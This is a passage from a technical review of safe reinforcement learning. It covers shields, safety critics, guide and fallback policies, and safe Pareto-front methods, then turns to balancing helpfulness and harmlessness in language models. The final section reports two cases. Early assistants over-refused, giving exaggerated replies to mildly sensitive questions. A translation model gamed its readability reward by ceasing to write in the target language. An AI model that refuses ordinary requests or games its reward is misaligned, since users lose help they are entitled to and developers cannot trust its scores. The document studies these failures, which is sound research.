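| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | Safety of every state visited | 1 − δ | The same for states, and where each action leads |
| LoSBO (Fiedler and colleagues) | True value of f at each setting tried | Certain | Safe settings, L, a noise bound |
| CoLSAFE-MDP (Murali and colleagues) | Safety of every state visited | 1 − δ | Safe states, L, the noise level, where each action leads |

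The first two methods limit only an average over rollouts. Limits at each step are stricter in that a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes. But the paper's learner starts without a known safe policy and may break these limits while it explores. In SafeOpt and LoSBO, f(x) is the value without noise. If the noise comes from the patient rather than the measuring instrument, a treatment with an acceptable f(x) can still go badly on a particular day.

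The probability 1 − δ applies to the entire training run. With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may include a violation, and the theorems put no limit on how serious it is. Reducing δ widens the confidence intervals and slows learning.

All of these results also depend on a small or smooth problem. The method from Liu and colleagues needs few enough states to visit each relevant one many times. SafeOpt checks a finite grid of settings, and a grid with 100 values for each of six settings has a trillion points. A robot that navigates by camera almost never receives the same image twice, so visit counts can't be used to estimate uncertainty, and methods for neural networks have to estimate it another way.

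## Limiting harm while a neural network explores

Methods for neural networks usually estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random values and learn from similar data. The networks tend to agree on situations that resemble the data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so engineers treat the spread of their predictions as a margin of error. Unlike the confidence bounds behind the zero-violation theorems, this margin comes with no proof that it is wide enough. Developers therefore add knowledge from outside the training run, such as a list of forbidden actions or a cautious policy, and measure how much harm remains.

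### Shields and action filters

A filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces forbidden ones before they reach the motors. If engineers work out the forbidden actions in advance from a model of the environment, researchers call the filter a shield. Suppose the coffee robot drives towards a staircase at 1 metre per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 25 cm to stop, so a shield that makes it brake 30 cm from the top step protects it from the first rollout, whatever the policy proposes. This protection depends on the engineers' model being right. If the model leaves out a wet floor that halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 50 cm to stop and goes over the edge.

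Other filters are learned, such as the Blocker that imitated a human overseer in Atari games. Honari and colleagues describe one method that calculates a correction to each risky action and another that trains a second policy to edit such actions.

A filter can also prevent the robot from learning which actions are dangerous. Suppose the robot proposes driving down the stairs and the filter brakes. If the training data show only that nothing bad happened, training won't discourage the robot from proposing it again. The learner therefore needs a signal whenever the filter blocks an action, like the penalty in the Atari experiments.

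### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts the future harm from an action. In Honari and colleagues' version, training moves the estimate towards 1 if the robot has failed, and otherwise towards γ times the estimate for the next step. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes failure certain three steps later should get a value of 0.9³, or 0.73, and one that makes it certain ten steps later should get 0.35. These estimates spread backwards from observed failures, so the critic can't learn which actions lead to failure until its training data includes some.

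Some methods use the critic to reject any action whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Others hand control to a recovery policy. Honari and colleagues' 2024 method, Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning, instead uses the critic to shrink the reward for risky actions, through the product and gate described earlier. It trains two critics and uses the higher of their estimates. The separate store of unsafe experiences keeps rare failures in the critics' training data.

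In the seven test tasks, four robots had to run without falling or exceeding a speed limit, two had to circle inside a safe zone, and a robot hand had to turn an egg without pressing harder than 20 newtons. Every rollout ended at the first violation. The new method had fewer failures and higher returns than all six alternatives in two tasks. In three others it had fewer failures with comparable returns, and in the remaining two it had higher returns with nearly the best safety record. To make the comparison fair, Honari and colleagues switched off pretraining for every method. This may have handicapped alternatives designed to start with a pretrained critic, and it meant that every critic had to learn about danger from violations during the test.

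The method also needed different settings for different robots. A more aggressive setting helped a two-legged robot get more reward with fewer violations, while a four-legged robot needed a more cautious one. Honari and colleagues suggest that differences in the robots' dynamics may explain this.

A critic's predictions are least reliable where data are missing, which is where they matter most during exploration. Using the most pessimistic of several critics helps, but the result depends on whether the learner compares their totals or their predictions for each objective. Suppose one critic predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 for an action, and another predicts a reward of 4 and no cost. If the learner subtracts cost from reward, the totals are 6 and 4, so it uses the second critic and treats the action as harmless. If it takes the worse figure for each objective separately, it gets a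 reward of 4 and a cost of 4. The total is then zero, lower than either critic's, so the learner may avoid a useful action.

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) identifies both problems. Its method first estimates safety cautiously, using only the uncertainty about safety. It then uses the correlation between the safety and reward objectives to make the reward estimate less pessimistic. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, the method achieved strong safety and learned at least about as fast as existing methods.

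### A warning before the first collision

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a text, to warn of a collision before it produced any cost. At every step, CLIP compared the camera image with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average danger score then helped raise the multiplier on cost.

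On one simulated driving task, the share of test rollouts with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 41% to 26%. An easier version and a harder version showed no such improvement. On a racing task with a cost limit of 25, adding the danger score to the multiplier update only lowered the average cost from 40.7 to 40.2. The cost fell to 22.5 only when the method also reduced CLIP's influence on ambiguous images, and the reward then fell from 63.8 to 31.8. Tetteh and Fleming describe this as a choice to put safety first, not an improvement in the trade-off. The multiplier changes only between batches of rollouts, so a warning during a lap can't prevent a crash later in that lap.

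### Pessimism in the policy update

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, build caution into the policy update itself. They start from the observation that a policy and its value predictions are unreliable where data are scarce, so an ordinary update can be overconfident. Their method adds a step to a standard update on reward minus weighted cost:

1. Find the small change to the policy's parameters that would most reduce the score, while keeping the policy's behaviour within a distance δ of the current policy.
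2. At these worse parameters, work out which direction would improve the score.
3. Go back to the original parameters and update them in that direction.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the policy draws an action from a bell curve, a is the action's distance from the average in standard deviations, and A is how much better than average the result was. An ordinary update shifts the average by an amount proportional to Aa. SHAPO replaces this with

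A Δ e^((a² − Δ²)/2),

where Δ is a − ρ for a bad result and a + ρ for a good one, and ρ = √(2δ). With ρ = 0.1 and an action three standard deviations out, the update is about 30% larger after a bad result and 24% smaller after a good one. For an action one standard deviation out, it changes by only 1%. Rare bad actions therefore count for more and rare good ones for less. At δ = 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the differences at three standard deviations are only about 4% per update.

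Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods: CPO, CRPO, a PID-controlled multiplier, and Saute RL, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. Two of the test tasks came from Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 10. In the other two, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run fast without falling. They tested Saute RL only on the Safety Gym tasks. Over five random seeds, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both across the benchmarks. It increased training time on one task from 85 to 100 minutes.

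The paper also reports fewer rollouts with extreme costs, which on the running tasks means fewer rollouts that end in a fall. Adding SHAPO consistently lowered the 95th percentile of cost per rollout for the four-legged robot. For the two-legged robot, the 95th percentile stayed near one, so Mani and colleagues report the 80th percentile instead. This means at least about one in twenty of the two-legged robot's rollouts still ended in a fall.

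SHAPO had some advantage in the comparison because the researchers tuned its two extra settings but kept the existing methods' settings fixed. However, SHAPO also improved the PID method at every starting multiplier they tried, so the extra tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

SHAPO does not keep every policy within the limit. Training starts from a random policy, and Mani and colleagues define the main aim of safe exploration as reducing the total cost of training while still learning a good policy. They also show that δ corresponds to a level of pessimism that depends on the number n of independent samples. The worse policy in step 1 sits z standard deviations below the expected score, where

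z = √(2nδ).

With δ = 0.0001, this is about the 33rd percentile after 1,000 samples and the 8th after 10,000. By this measure, the method is least cautious at the start, when the robot knows least. Mani and colleagues consider this desirable because strong early pessimism would suppress exploration. A robot that could break in its first hour would still need another safeguard.

### A guide policy trained elsewhere

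A developer with a laboratory or simulator can let a policy make its mistakes there. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a guide policy in a setting where safety violations are acceptable. The guide receives the cost signal but no task reward, because the later task may be unknown. It also receives a small reward for the distance it moves at each step, because otherwise it could stay safe by remaining in one corner.

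On the real task, each rollout begins with a second policy, called the student. The first time the student incurs a penalty for unsafe behavior, the guide takes over for the rest of the rollout. The student also earns extra reward for actions that the guide would probably choose. This reward has the same automatically adjusted weight as the penalty, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own behavior is unsafe and follows the task reward more freely once its penalties are low.

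The tests used three Safety Gym navigation tasks, ranging from one with a single fixed hazard to one with eight hazards that moved between rollouts. Only this method and one other kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. The other method used an expert that could already do the task, and its student did not learn to act safely without the expert. A version of this method that gradually reduced the guide's share of the rollouts, regardless of what the student did, exceeded the limit in some tasks.

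Waiting for the first unsafe action suits a limit that permits a few of them per rollout, as in these tests. It would be useless for the coffee robot at the top of a staircase, where the first unsafe action would make it fall.

### A prior policy that takes over when the model is uncertain

Wendl and colleagues switch before the harm happens. Their method, SOOPER, needs a prior policy that is safe but may do the task poorly. It also trains an ensemble as a world model, which predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of an action. Before each action a in state s, it tests whether

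C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where C is the discounted cost of the rollout so far, t is the step number and d is the limit. Q is the predicted further cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the prior policy. It includes an extra charge at every predicted step, which grows with the networks' disagreement. If the test fails, the prior policy acts instead.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12 and the predicted further cost is 8, ignoring discounting. In a familiar corridor, the amount added for uncertainty might be 2, so the total is 22 and the learner's action goes ahead. In an unfamiliar corridor, the amount added might be 7, so the total is 27 and the prior policy takes over. Because Q describes a fixed prior policy, it is a steadier target than the cost of a policy that is still learning.

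The learner practises inside the world model, where dangerous actions do no damage. An imagined rollout ends where the prior policy would take over, and its final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover whenever it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks' predictions differ, so later real rollouts collect data that reduce the uncertainty. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner had no signal that the prior policy was overriding it, and it continued to incur high costs in two tasks.

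Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training rollout. They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of rollouts. The proof assumes known bounds on how fast and irregularly the environment can change, a model whose error margins contain the true values, and a prior policy that is safe in every environment consistent with the initial knowledge. Neural networks do not guarantee such margins, but Wendl and colleagues report that their ensemble's estimates were reliable in practice. In a test with a pole on a cart, a larger penalty for uncertainty kept costs within the limit more consistently without a large loss of reward.

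The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including walking robots, navigation and a race car. Each prior policy came from a simulator that differed from the test environment. The experiments compared SOOPER with CRPO, SAILR (an earlier method that also hands control to a backup policy) and a primal-dual method, all starting from the same prior policies. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any other method that also stayed within the limit. The researchers generally estimated costs by averaging 128 rollouts, so individual rollouts may have exceeded the limit.

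They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. The cost of hitting a tyre grew with the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit. A second version started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and also stayed within the limit.

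### When protection blocks learning

A safe fallback can still slow learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared two fallbacks, a policy trained on the larger goal and a rule that braked. Both kept the cost within the limit, but learning was slower with the brake because a stationary robot discovers little. With either fallback, learners that started from scratch did not master the task in 200 rollouts.

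Yang, Simão and colleagues found a similar problem when only the guide collected data. Training was safe, but the student never learned a safe and effective policy of its own. When only the student collected data, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training. The student needs some control to see the results of its own choices.

In Wendl and colleagues' test, it was essential to start the learner as a copy of a safe policy. In Yang, Simão and colleagues' experiments, copying didn't make training safe and sometimes made it worse. The results probably differ because Wendl and colleagues' prior policy had learned almost the same task, whereas the copied policies in the other study had learned only to move around safely.

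### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

A guide or prior policy from a simulator is safe only if the simulator represents the dangers correctly. Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that their guide's safety carries over when the real limit is at least as high as the training limit and the guide's observations include everything that affects future cost. They acknowledge that the guide may provide no useful safety information if the cost function or the environment's behaviour changes. They also leave the guide's own violations and training time out of their results, arguing that one guide can serve many tasks, so the training needed per task becomes small.

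In a simulated race car experiment, Wendl and colleagues took the prior policy from a model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground and tested SOOPER on one that included this interaction. SOOPER stayed within the limit. For these simulated transfers, they had trained the prior policies on many variations of the simulator and added a penalty wherever the variations gave different predictions. SOOPER also remained safe when they disturbed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

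These variations help with quantities that the engineers know about but can't measure exactly. For example, varying the friction of a simulated floor can prepare the coffee robot for a wet corridor. It doesn't help the robot avoid a glass door that is missing from every version of the simulator, because the way is clear in all of them.

### Choosing a device

| Device | Needed in advance | Guarantee during training | Effect on performance |
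|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Forbidden actions and a correct model of their results | Certain, if the model is right and a safe action always exists | Can block actions needed for the task |
| Critic in the reward (Honari and colleagues) | A signal for failure | None; the theorem covers only the finished policy | Similar or higher returns than rivals, after tuning |
| SHAPO (Mani and colleagues) | A cost function | None | Usually no loss of reward; about 18% more training time on one task |
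| Guide (Yang, Simão and colleagues) | A place where violations are acceptable and costs match the real task | Covers the guide's average cost, not its combination with the student | Slow if the guide keeps too much control |
| Prior policy and world model (Wendl and colleagues) | A safe policy, usually from a simulator or recorded data | Expected cost in every rollout, with high probability; unproven for neural networks | Low reward at first, then up to about twice the prior policy's on the real car |

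If a single violation is unacceptable, only the shield offers the right kind of protection, and only if the engineers can model the hazard, because the other methods limit an average or learn from violations. If an average limit is enough and a safe policy already exists, SOOPER has the strongest evidence of the methods here, because it stayed within the limit both in simulation and on a real machine. SHAPO suits a simulator where falls do little harm and the developer wants fewer of them. A critic that starts with no data also belongs in such a simulator, at least until it has seen enough failures to recognise new ones.

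## Mapping the trade-offs without running unsafe policies

A limit on harm still leaves a choice among the policies that meet it. The café that owns the coffee robot may want speed during the morning rush and a long battery life in the evening. To decide how much of one to give up for the other, the owner needs to see the whole Pareto front. The front also shows where giving up a little of one objective gains a lot of another. A developer who trained at a single limit would miss the steep drop in reward that Spoor and colleagues found in one navigation task.

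### Training once for each weight

The usual way to find the Pareto front is to train a policy on a weighted sum of the objectives, change the weights and train again. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) point out in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* that each trade-off then takes a full training run. If one of the objectives is to avoid harm, some of these runs will produce harmful policies.

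The earlier policies A, B and C have rewards (r) of 2, 5 and 10 and costs (c) of 0, 2 and 4. We can score them by (1 − w)r − wc, with one training run for each weight w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. C scores highest at the seven weights from 0 to 0.6, and A scores highest at the other four. If the cost limit is 2, seven of the eleven runs end with C, which has twice the allowed cost, and none ends with B, which meets the limit exactly. When w is near 0, cost has almost no effect on training.

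A safer approach is to set the same limit on harm for every run and use the weights only to balance speed against battery life. But most constrained methods exceed the limit during training, and a developer who trains separately for 20 preferences goes through 20 such training periods.

### Deleting the unsafe policies afterwards

A developer with a good simulator might accept the unsafe runs and delete the unsafe policies from the ordinary front at the end. This can leave no policies at all, as in the first coffee-robot example, because a single unsafe policy can dominate every safe one and keep them all off that front.

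If the limit applies to average cost and the robot may choose between policies at random, the safe front can contain a mixture that sometimes runs an unsafe policy. Suppose an unsafe policy U scores (5, 5) on speed and economy with a cost of 3, a safe policy S scores (4, 4) with a cost of 0, and the limit is 1. Running U a third of the time and S otherwise gives an average cost of 1 and scores of about (4.3, 4.3), which beats S on both objectives. This mixture is the whole safe front, but it never appears on the ordinary front because U beats it. The developer therefore has to apply the limit during the search.

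### Using constraints to find points on the front

A policy that maximises reward under a cost limit is normally also on the Pareto front between reward and cost, since no other policy earns more reward at the same or lower cost. Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) used this connection to build a method called LP3, described in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*. LP3 treats each cost as another objective and, while training the policy, learns which preference among the objectives satisfies the constraints. Methods that use automatically adjusted Lagrange multipliers are a special case. One version of LP3 learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for developers who don't yet know the exact limit.

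*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints to fill gaps in a Pareto front. Its method, C-MORL, first trains a few policies in parallel at fixed weights. With two objectives and six policies, the weights on the first objective might be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. C-MORL then picks the policies whose neighbours on the front are furthest away and extends each in several directions, each time maximising one objective while keeping every other at or above a fraction β of its current value. With β = 0.9, a policy that scores 5 on speed and 7 on battery saving can become faster as long as battery saving stays at 6.3 or more. When a user later states a preference, C-MORL picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, without further training.

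C-MORL covered more of the possible outcomes than its rivals on all ten benchmarks. On the hardest, a building-heating task with nine objectives, three of the five rival methods exceeded a 100-hour limit. However, C-MORL's constraints are minimum levels of performance, not limits on harm. Its first stage also includes policies trained with all the weight on one objective. The minimum levels also change during training, because each step sets them from the latest policy. At β = 0.9, ten steps could in principle reduce an objective to 35% of its original value. A developer who wants a safe front would have to add fixed limits on harm to both stages.

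*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) does set cost limits. It extends CRPO, the algorithm that switches between improving reward and reducing cost, to handle more than one reward.

With several performance objectives, an update that improves their average can make one of them worse. Suppose a robot's policy has two adjustable parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 10 to speed but subtracts 1 from battery saving, and raising the second by one unit adds 1 to battery saving. The gradients list these effects, (10, 0) for speed and (−1, 1) for battery saving. Their average is (4.5, 0.5), and a step in that direction makes the robot faster but uses more battery. A step in the direction (1, 2) improves both. Gu and colleagues' method looks for a direction near the weighted average of the gradients that makes the smallest improvement among the objectives as large as possible.

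In tests with a simulated walking robot, this method scored more than 600 points for movement and more than 800 for height, compared with about 250 and 800 for LP3. On another robot, treating the cost as an objective as well as a limit helped. Gu and colleagues suggest that this keeps the policy away from the edge of the safe region, where the algorithm would otherwise keep switching between the two kinds of update.

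These tests provide little evidence about safety early in training. On all but one of the multi-objective tasks, the method started correcting violations only after 40 epochs (blocks of training), and on the remaining one after 5. The theory covers the policy the algorithm returns, whose expected cost may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Each run also produces only one trade-off, so mapping the front would repeat the early violations for every preference.

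*Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines constraints with a rule that improves whichever objective is doing worst. This suits a developer who wants one fair compromise and doesn't need to map the trade-offs.

### One policy for every preference

Rownak and colleagues avoid the repeated training by making the preference an extra input to the policy. They trained such a policy to manage the power system of a heavy hybrid vehicle with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and nitrogen oxide emissions. The battery had to finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. Each group of training rollouts used one preference, usually drawn at random. In a representative run, the trained policy met the battery requirement for all 32 preferences tested on each of six driving cycles, some of which were not in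 the training data. Training took about as long as a single run with fixed weights.

The preference a user enters may not be the one used in training. Some methods divide each objective by its spread across a group of rollouts before applying the weights. If fuel has a spread of 1 and emissions a spread of 4, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.8 for fuel and 0.2 for emissions. The distortion also changes as the policy changes. Rownak and colleagues therefore apply the weights first and then rescale the total.

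The battery requirement works through a penalty, so training rollouts can still violate it. Even if they meet it, the finished policy may not, because actions are randomized only during training. In an earlier version of the method, the penalty's multiplier shrank towards zero while the training rollouts met the requirement, and the finished policy then missed it. Rownak and colleagues now keep the multiplier above a fixed minimum.

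### A score that can reach every safe trade-off

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published two algorithms for finding safe trade-offs and proved that every policy the algorithms run is safe with high probability. The cost limits stay fixed, and the user's preference affects only the balance among the performance objectives.

Weighted sums are awkward for this purpose even when every candidate is safe. Suppose a quick policy scores 7 on speed and 5 on battery saving, a thrifty one scores 5 and 7, and both are exactly at the safety limit. Choosing between them at random can give any pair of average scores on the straight line between the two, depending on the probabilities used, and each pair adds up to 12. A weighted sum selects the quick policy if speed has more than half the weight and the thrifty one if it has less. At exactly half, every mixture ties, so no weighting selects a particular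 mixture. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studied the problem without safety limits, also found that weighted sums can give users poor control over the result.

Li and colleagues instead use smooth Tchebycheff scoring, which Qiu and colleagues had used without safety limits. It gives a policy the score

μ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ)/μ ),

and lower scores are better. Vᵢ is the policy's expected result on objective i, and Vᵢ* is the best result that any safe policy can achieve on that objective. The preference weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The small constant ι keeps every shortfall above zero, and μ controls the smoothing. When μ is very small, the score is close to the largest weighted shortfall, as in ordinary Tchebycheff scoring. In the example, both best results are 7. With μ and ι at 0.1, the two rules choose as follows.

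| Weight on speed | Weighted sum: speed, battery saving | Smooth Tchebycheff: speed, battery saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5, 7 | 5.3, 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 5, 7 | 5.7, 6.3 |
| 0.5 | Any mixture | 6, 6 |
| 0.6 | 7, 5 | 6.3, 5.7 |
| 0.75 | 7, 5 | 6.7, 5.3 |

Li and colleagues prove that the policies with the best score, as the weights range over all positive values, are exactly the safe Pareto optimal policies. A policy off the safe front can't have the best score, because some other safe policy does better on one objective and no worse on the rest, and so has a lower (better) score.

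The proof that maximizing the score can reach every point on the front uses the shape of the set of safe outcomes. Because the learner may choose at random, this set is convex and has flat sides. Through any point on the front there is a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) that no safe outcome lies beyond. Li and colleagues show how to choose weights that give that point the highest score on the line, and no safe outcome can then score higher. They also prove that all the best policies for given weights have the same results on every objective, so one solution for each set of weights is enough.

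*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) shows that in problems without safety limits, the best outcome changes gradually as the weights change, under mild conditions on the preferences. A user who tries closely spaced preferences will therefore not miss a large part of the front between two of them.

### Learning one trade-off safely

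The score requires the best safe result on each objective, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Li and colleagues' first algorithm, CSTRL, therefore trains several policies side by side. The main policy aims for the user's preferred trade-off. For each objective there is also an auxiliary policy, which maximises that objective alone within the cost limits. With two objectives, each round takes three rollouts. A round has four steps:

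1. The learner changes each policy to favour actions with high optimistic reward estimates. It represents a policy by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and multiplies these frequencies by e^(η × estimated reward), where η is a step size.
2. The new frequencies may break a cost limit or be impossible in the environment. A safe projection replaces them with the closest frequencies that fit the data and would meet the limits if costs were as low as the data allow.
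3. Costs may really be higher, so before each rollout the learner applies the fallback probability described earlier.
4. The learner compares the main policy with the auxiliary ones and gives more emphasis to objectives with large weighted shortfalls.

For example, suppose the auxiliary policies have reached 7 on speed and 7 on battery saving, while the main policy scores 6.5 and 5.5. With equal preference weights, the next update puts more emphasis on battery saving.

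Each auxiliary policy pursues a single objective, so these policies correspond to the ends of the weight range. In an ordinary sweep without cost limits, a robot trained only for speed might be the most dangerous. CSTRL applies the same projection and fallback to the auxiliary policies as to the main one, and the safety proof covers them all.

After T rounds, CSTRL averages the visit frequencies of the main policies and returns the policy that has those average frequencies. This policy is safe because expected cost is linear in the frequencies, so averaging safe policies keeps the expected cost within the limits. Calculating the policy exactly would require the true transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate. However, choosing one of the executed policies at random and running it for a whole rollout would give the same expected rewards and costs.

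### The price of a narrow safety margin

The gap between this policy's score and the best possible one shrinks as 1/√T. Its size also depends on the same factor as the number of fallback runs,

d²/(τ − γ)²,

where τ is the cost limit and γ is the known safe policy's expected cost. Here d is the number of steps that the limit covers. It equals the largest possible cost, because each step costs at most 1. If there are several limits, the largest factor counts.

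Halving the margin τ − γ quadruples the factor. The error shrinks only as 1/√T, so keeping the same guarantee then takes about 16 times as many rounds. A developer who can find a more cautious starting policy may therefore need far less training, even if that policy performs badly.

The bound is very loose for realistic amounts of training. Its main term is the factor above multiplied by

H³S^(3/2)√(A/T),

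where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 2, this term falls below 10, the largest gap possible, only after about 25 billion rounds. That is before constants and logarithms. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound suggests, but Li and colleagues report no experiments that would show it.

### Exploring once and choosing later

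CSTRL needs a preference before it starts and has to explore again for each new one. The second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, separates exploration from planning. While it explores, it ignores the performance objectives and gives the learner a bonus for visiting states and trying actions it has little data on. The bonus is the larger of two uncertainties, one about the rewards and one about which state comes next. Every exploratory policy still goes through the safe projection and the fallback.

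After exploration ends, the algorithm runs no more rollouts. When a user states a preference, it uses the data already collected to calculate the best safe result on each objective, then improves a main policy over K planning steps. The error shrinks as 1/√T + 1/√K, where T is now the number of exploratory rollouts. More planning steps take only computing time, but they can't make up for too few rollouts.

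The café could therefore use one policy in the morning and another in the evening, and change either the next day, without sending an untrained robot back into the corridor. The same cost estimates apply to every preference, so if they are right, the planned policies are safe for all of them. But the data may not cover a new objective. For example, if nobody recorded noise during exploration, the data can't show which safe policy is quietest.

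Exploring for every possible preference also takes more data. PF-CSTRL's error bound has an extra factor of H√S, so in the example with 10 steps and 10 states, it needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as CSTRL. With two objectives, CSTRL takes three rollouts per round, while PF-CSTRL takes one. By these worst-case bounds, PF-CSTRL would save rollouts only for a user with more than about 330 preferences. The actual break-even point could be much lower or higher, because one bound may be looser than the other.

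A learner may not need to explore if suitable data already exist. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* presents a method that learns a policy from an existing dataset under a constraint, using pessimistic estimates where the data are uncertain. This avoids new violations during learning, but the method can learn only from the situations in the dataset.

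### Limits of the safe mapping guarantee

The zero-violation guarantee requires a strictly safe policy known in advance. Without one, the learner needs the search phase described earlier, which can be long and may break the limits. In the example with 10 states, if the safest policy has a margin of 2, the theoretical bound on the search is about a million rollouts, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

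The guarantee also covers only expected costs, so an individual rollout can still have a far higher cost. The proof that the score reaches the whole safe front requires randomised policies, so developers who want a deterministic policy can't rely on it. Li and colleagues leave the deterministic case to future work.

The algorithms also count visits to a finite set of states, so they can't work directly from camera images. For a robot that navigates by camera, a developer could train a preference-conditioned policy in a simulator. On the real robot, a cautious prior policy could take over whenever the predicted cost gets too high. The user could then change the trade-off without retraining, but neither Li and colleagues' proofs nor Rownak and colleagues' tests cover that combination.

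## Weighting helpfulness against harmlessness in language models

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and one that answers every request will sometimes explain how to make a poison. The developer wants something in between. The weight that sets this balance can enter training in four places:

- the share of harmlessness examples in the training data
- the coefficients on separate reward models
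- the scale on which each reward model gives its scores
- the share of safety tasks among all the tasks the model practises.

Only the coefficients look like weights, so a developer can shift the balance through the other three without meaning to.

### The mix of training data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to language models and compared two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better answer, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about harmlessness from none to all in steps of 10%.

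Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance on comparisons of harmlessness, and vice versa. This makes sense if the two aims conflict, since a model that has learned only to favour useful answers will tend to prefer the better plan for a bank robbery. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness examples from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

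Chatbots trained on these rewards could still put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. This happened partly because refusing is easy to learn and earns a very high harmlessness score, while being helpful takes skill. The data also contributed. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, so the model could learn from their choices what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

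Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a test in which researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, perhaps because the model already had enough helpfulness data. In Bai and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, every harmlessness example replaced a helpfulness example. An average score can also miss over-refusal, since few ordinary questions are harmless but sound dangerous.

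### Why equal weights can be unequal

Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score with equal weights. If the answers to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 2 in helpfulness and 0.2 in harmlessness, a typical difference in helpfulness changes the total ten times as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. Harmlessness would need ten times the weight of helpfulness for the two to count equally.

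Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, doesn't correct this. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The division rescales the total but leaves the proportions inside it unchanged. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in very large groups the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

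(σᵢ² + X) / (σ σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X is the reward's covariance with the other rewards. In the example, if the two scores are unrelated, the correlation is 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. If the scores conflict, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, the figure for harmlessness drops to −0.42. Training would then tend to favour the more harmful answers, even though both weights are positive and equal.

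MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them. Both correlations in the example then become 0.71 if the scores are unrelated and 0.5 if they conflict.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to raise its Japanese readability score by no longer writing in Japanese. An AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. A large penalty for using the wrong language cut the share to about 1% under either method, but a developer can add such a penalty only after noticing the problem.

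Developers do not always want rewards to have equal influence. In another test, one reward favoured long answers and the other a set length, and MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when objectives differ in priority, as with safety and style.

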